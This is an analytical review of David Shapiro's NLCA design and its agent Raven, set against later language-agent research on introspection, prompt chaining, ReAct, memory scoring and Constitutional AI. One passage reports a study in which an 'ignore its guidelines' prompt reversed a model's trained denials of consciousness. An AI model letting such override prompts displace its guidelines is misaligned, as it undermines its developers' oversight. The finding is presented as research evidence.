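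Raven described itself inconsistently. It told Dave that it was not sentient and could not feel, but at other times it said it was proud and had been angry. Shapiro traced the anger to faulty notes in the corpus. Both the denials and the claims of feeling came from a model continuing a prompt, so the denials are not necessarily more believable.

Small changes in wording can reverse such statements. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) discusses a test that Reed Berkowitz ran on GPT-3. A Google engineer had asked another chatbot whether it wanted more people to know that it was sentient, and it had said yes. Berkowitz asked GPT-3 the same question but added "not" before "sentient". In some runs GPT-3 agreed that it was not sentient, and in another it said it was sentient.

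Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found the same instability in a small model whose developers had published its training stages. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 replies. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25 attempts. Šekrst concludes that trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than trained claims of it. Shapiro's book has an example of GPT-3, a different model, also describing itself to fit the prompt. He wrote a constitution for Rosco, a heartbroken cowboy, and GPT-3 answered as a man who could never trust his sweetheart again.

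A better test would check whether Raven's explanations were true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's description of its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) turns the second requirement into a test of whether changing the state changes the description.

NLCA is unusually well suited to such tests because its notes are in plain text. A tester could change a note in the corpus, such as one recording uncertainty about an answer, and see whether Raven's account of its reasoning changed to match. The tester could also ask Raven why it gave the mustard advice, delete the note it cited and run the output prompt again many times. If Raven still gave the advice just as often, the note probably wasn't the reason.

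*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds a requirement that would be harder for NLCA to meet. A model doesn't count as introspecting if it works out its state by reading its own earlier output, which is how NLCA is supposed to explain itself. For Shapiro's purposes, it seems fair to reply that the database is part of the system, so reading it is a way of looking inward. A person can, after all, use a diary to explain last week's decision accurately. But success would then show that NLCA keeps and retrieves records well, not that it was aware of what was happening inside GPT-3.

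Later models show some evidence of that kind of awareness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a researcher inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model could describe the concept. For example, it reported something "overly intense" when the concept was text in capital letters.

Raven did poorly even on simpler questions about itself. When Dave asked it to explain its statement that it was not online, it replied that it was trying to learn how to have conversations. When he asked it to describe its corpus, it confused its corpus with its memory database and answered that the corpus was a database of all its thoughts. Dave had just told it that the corpus was a text document composed whenever it needed to think, and that its memories were stored in a database. When he asked how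 it would describe him, it answered, "I am not sentient." Shapiro writes that NLCA must connect a user's "you" with its own "I" before it can explain its actions, and in that exchange Raven could not reliably tell "you" from "I".

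## Did it anticipate later AI agents, and how was it received?

By 2023 researchers were building many systems with the same outline as NLCA: a language model, a store of text outside it, and a program that fills in prompts from the store. They called these systems language agents. Shapiro described one in July 2021, before most of the best-known papers on the subject. That makes his book an early example, but showing that he influenced anyone would take separate evidence, such as a citation, because people with the same tool and the same problems often reach similar solutions.

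### What came before the book, and what came after

In 2020, before NLCA, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds text related to a question and gives the model both. NLCA did the same when it searched its database. Shapiro went further by having GPT-3 write many of the questions and by searching records of the system's own past as well as reference works.

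Prompt chaining appeared in academic work about three months after the book. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) defines it much as Shapiro does. In the main example, a user wants to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly note with suggestions. A single prompt produced a vague paragraph, while a chain that listed the problems, suggested fixes for each and then wrote the note did noticeably better. Wu and colleagues also tested the idea, which Shapiro had not. Twenty people did tasks with and without chaining, using the same model, and got better results with chaining about 82% of the time. Participants could also correct the text between steps, which would have helped with the errors that spread through Raven's prompts.

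NLCA always worked in the same order and replied regardless of what its search had found. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as searching Wikipedia, reads the result and repeats this until it is ready to answer. In the exchange about Canada, a loop like this could have let GPT-3 search again after finding that its notes lacked the country's area.

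ReAct's gains were uneven. It judged factual claims correctly 60.9% of the time, against 56.3% for a model that reasoned in writing without looking anything up. On questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the other model's failures and none of ReAct's. But other reasoning errors, such as repeating the same step, explained 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of the other model's. Unhelpful searches caused another 23% of ReAct's failures, and NLCA was exposed to the same problem.

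*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that ReAct succeeds because it mixes reasoning with action. In simulated household tasks, the gains came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the new task. This fits Shapiro's observation that Raven replied best when its prompt included similar past situations.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, September 2023) is the work closest to Shapiro's overall thesis, and it makes a more careful case for merging language models with cognitive architectures. The if-then rules behind architectures such as Soar began as rules for rewriting strings of text. A language model also extends a string, choosing the continuation by probability. If this similarity holds, methods for controlling rule systems may also work for language models.

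Their framework divides an agent into memory, actions and a process for making decisions. NLCA's memory fits it well. The corpus is working memory, the saved chats are a record of experience, Wikipedia supplies facts about the world, and the prompts and Python code hold the procedures. NLCA's decision-making fits less well, because an agent in the framework can propose several actions, evaluate them and select one. Shapiro had written a prompt that evaluated and improved proposed actions, but Raven's output step wrote a single reply and posted it.

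### Two ways of scoring memories

NLCA's inner loop has its closest match in *Generative Agents* (2023). Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated village with 25 characters run by ChatGPT, who planned their days, talked to each other and remembered what had happened. The program stored each character's memories as short texts and scored them to decide which ones to put in the next prompt:

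**score = recency + importance + relevance**

Kernel search adds recency, novelty and neglect. Both formulas scale three terms from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, so they look alike when written out.

Kernel search, however, picks one memory to think about when nothing in particular is going on, while the village program picks memories that bear on a situation the character is already in. The village program measures relevance by comparing numerical representations of each memory and the situation. ChatGPT also rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. This importance score is what kernel search most obviously lacks.

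The formulas also treat recent use in opposite ways. In the village, a memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved it. Before rescaling, the score is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week, so the program is more likely to retrieve a memory it has just used. This makes sense in a conversation, where people need to remember what was just said. Shapiro's kernel search has a neglect term that favours unused memories instead. This is a good idea that the village formula lacks, because someone with spare time might do well to return to a forgotten task.

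Both systems write reflections and save them. The village program starts reflecting when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. ChatGPT generates three broad questions from the character's latest 100 memories. The program retrieves memories related to each question, and ChatGPT draws conclusions from them, citing by number the memories it used. A student character named Klaus was asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he named a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

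Park and colleagues then measured how much each part helped. A hundred people ranked the characters' answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores. The full system scored 29.89. Without reflections it scored 26.88, without reflections or plans 25.64, and without any memories 21.21. Plain records of events accounted for about half of the total improvement, and reflections for about a third.

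This is better evidence for the idea behind dossiers than anything in Shapiro's book, but it concerns believability, not accuracy. One character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations* because the model confused him with the eighteenth-century economist. Reflections may also help less when agents have tasks to complete. In the later tests by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, storing a model's conclusions alongside its records usually made agents perform worse.

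### Is there any sign of influence?

None of *AI Chains*, *ReAct*, *Generative Agents* and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* cites Shapiro, though they do cite each other. *Generative Agents* cites *AI Chains*, and Carrie Cai worked on both. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan worked on both *ReAct* and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. These citations and shared authors connect the papers in a line of development that doesn't include NLCA.

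The dates also suggest that *AI Chains* developed independently. Wu and colleagues surveyed 73 online demonstrations of language models and last checked the links in August 2021, the month Shapiro announced his book. They cite research from earlier that year on asking a model to elaborate on a problem before solving it. Some of these researchers may have seen Shapiro's book or forum posts, but nothing in their papers suggests it.

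Later writers date the idea of combining language models with cognitive architectures to after Shapiro's book. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) writes that others had proposed strengthening language models this way "albeit very recently", and begins with examples from 2023. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, credits Sumers and colleagues with placing language agents in the tradition of cognitive architectures. Shapiro did so two years before them, but his work was easy to overlook because he had no experiments or peer-reviewed paper.

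### Two kinds of constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a constitution for its AI. In December 2022, about 17 months after Shapiro's book, its researchers described Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to change the network itself through training. First, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and its judgments guide further training.

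Shapiro's constitution was a prompt given to GPT-3 while Raven was running, and it did not change the model's weights. The advantage of this approach is that anyone can edit the prompt in a minute and check the log to see exactly which rules the model received. When principles are trained into a network, nobody can read them from its weights, and changing them requires retraining.

A prompt's weakness is that the model has to apply it correctly every time, which GPT-3 failed to do in the mustard chat. Training can make safe answers more likely even without a rule in the prompt, though it doesn't guarantee them. Developers can also train a model on general principles and then add rules for a particular job to the prompt.

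Shapiro and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as providing ethical alignment "within an autonomous agent architecture", but it is a way of training a model. The shared word "constitution" is weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed from Shapiro, because it is an obvious name for a document that sets out aims and limits.

### Which parts lasted?

When Shapiro announced the book on OpenAI's forum as daveshapautomator, one reader congratulated him and asked how long its principles would apply, given how fast the field was moving. Five years later, the book's memory design has lasted better than its chains of prompts.

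Adorni and Grosso (2026), in *Natural Language Programming*, point out that other software still has to rebuild the state of a conversation for the model from earlier messages, searches and stored notes. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces a similar idea, that an agent should manage its own memory, from the simulated village to the files of notes that coding agents now use. Shapiro's inner loop was an earlier attempt to make an agent do this.

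His habit of keeping everything has held up less well. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* argues that compressing memory often matters more than accumulating it. Adorni and Grosso describe a design that condenses records of single events into daily summaries and then monthly ones. The design also re-examines old memories, which could catch errors such as Raven's false note about Canada.

ReAct's loop of thought, action and result is also still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, presents it as a general method for agents that call tools. NLCA generated thoughts and ran searches, but it could not move freely back and forth between them.

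Much of the rest worked around GPT-3's limits. Current models can take in whole books at once, and developers train them to reason through a problem before answering, so one call can often replace Raven's dozens of prompts. A program may still split up a task to check each step or save money, but it no longer has to in order to get a sensible reply.

One reader anticipated part of this. On 30 August 2021, tristen0064 asked in *Now Available* why Shapiro was using the basic versions of OpenAI's models instead of those trained to follow instructions. Yao and colleagues later tested ReAct with an instruction-trained GPT-3, which completed 78.4% of a set of household tasks, compared with 70.9% for PaLM, a much larger Google model. They suggested that the instruction training might explain the difference.

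Shapiro was far too cautious about hardware. He expected desktop computers to run models like GPT-3 in about 20 years, and phones in 20 to 30. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Better training has since made much smaller models more capable. Gemma-4-31B, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou used to run agents, has about 31 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 16 gigabytes and fit on a high-end home graphics card. The desktop forecast was therefore wrong by about 15 years. Phones can already run smaller language models, though these vary more in quality.

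### Readers and critics

The book had a small and mostly friendly audience. On OpenAI's forum, one reader thanked Shapiro, who posted as daveshapautomator, for his generosity and mentioned an interest in designing their own system to move toward AGI. The forum listed 2,214 views for the thread introducing RAVEN and 624 for the one announcing the book's free text on GitHub. Scholarly citations are hard to find, apart from one in a paper by Shapiro himself.

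The most detailed criticism is in the November 2021 AI Dreams thread on Shapiro's book. A poster called frankinstien found the book thin on architecture and relational databases too brittle. He also objected to stamping each memory with a single time, because this loses how long events lasted. He was promoting a rival design called Amanda, so he was not neutral. But he was right on a more important point, that neural networks should be trained to use a calculator rather than learn to add, since computers already add more efficiently. Agents now routinely use calculators, search engines and other programs, while NLCA left nearly everything except storage and search to GPT-3.

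In the same thread, a user named MikeB wrote of current language systems in general, "Don't know how they can claim to be cognitive". Sun raises a similar doubt, arguing that language models capture something like human intuition, but that a humanlike mind also needs explicit reasoning with rules and motives of its own. NLCA has written aims and a step-by-step procedure, but GPT-3 interprets the aims and does the reasoning at each step. On Sun's view, that would be intuition organised by a checklist, which falls short of a model of the mind but can still be useful.

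### What Shapiro did next

Shapiro first concentrated on the aims. He announced *Benevolent by Design* on OpenAI's forum in April 2022, with the subtitle *Six words to safeguard humanity*. The aims, "Reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding", are six words long. He published another book that year, *Symphony of Thought*, and another design, MARAGI, which used language models for conversation, planning and representing knowledge.

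In 2023, Shapiro and three co-authors at Clemson University proposed the Autonomous Cognitive Entity, a design with six layers. The top layer handles moral reasoning, and the ones below it handle strategy, the system's model of itself, planning, switching between tasks and carrying them out. Shapiro and his colleagues criticize similar designs, including NLCA, for having no layer dedicated to moral reasoning. NLCA had a constitution, but nothing enforced it. In the new design, the top layer can read what all the others are doing and step in, which might have stopped the advice about eating mustard. The team left benchmark tests of the design to future work.

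It is also more modest than the book. Shapiro announced in the book's 2021 blurb that AGI had arrived, but two years later he and his co-authors warned against concluding too early that language models fully capture common sense or general reasoning.

Shapiro has since shifted his attention from building such machines to their effect on jobs. In *Post-labor Economics explained in 10 minutes*, from September 2026, he set out to explain how money and power will work under full automation, and announced that his book on the subject, *Labor Zero*, was available to pre-order (Shapiro, 2026).
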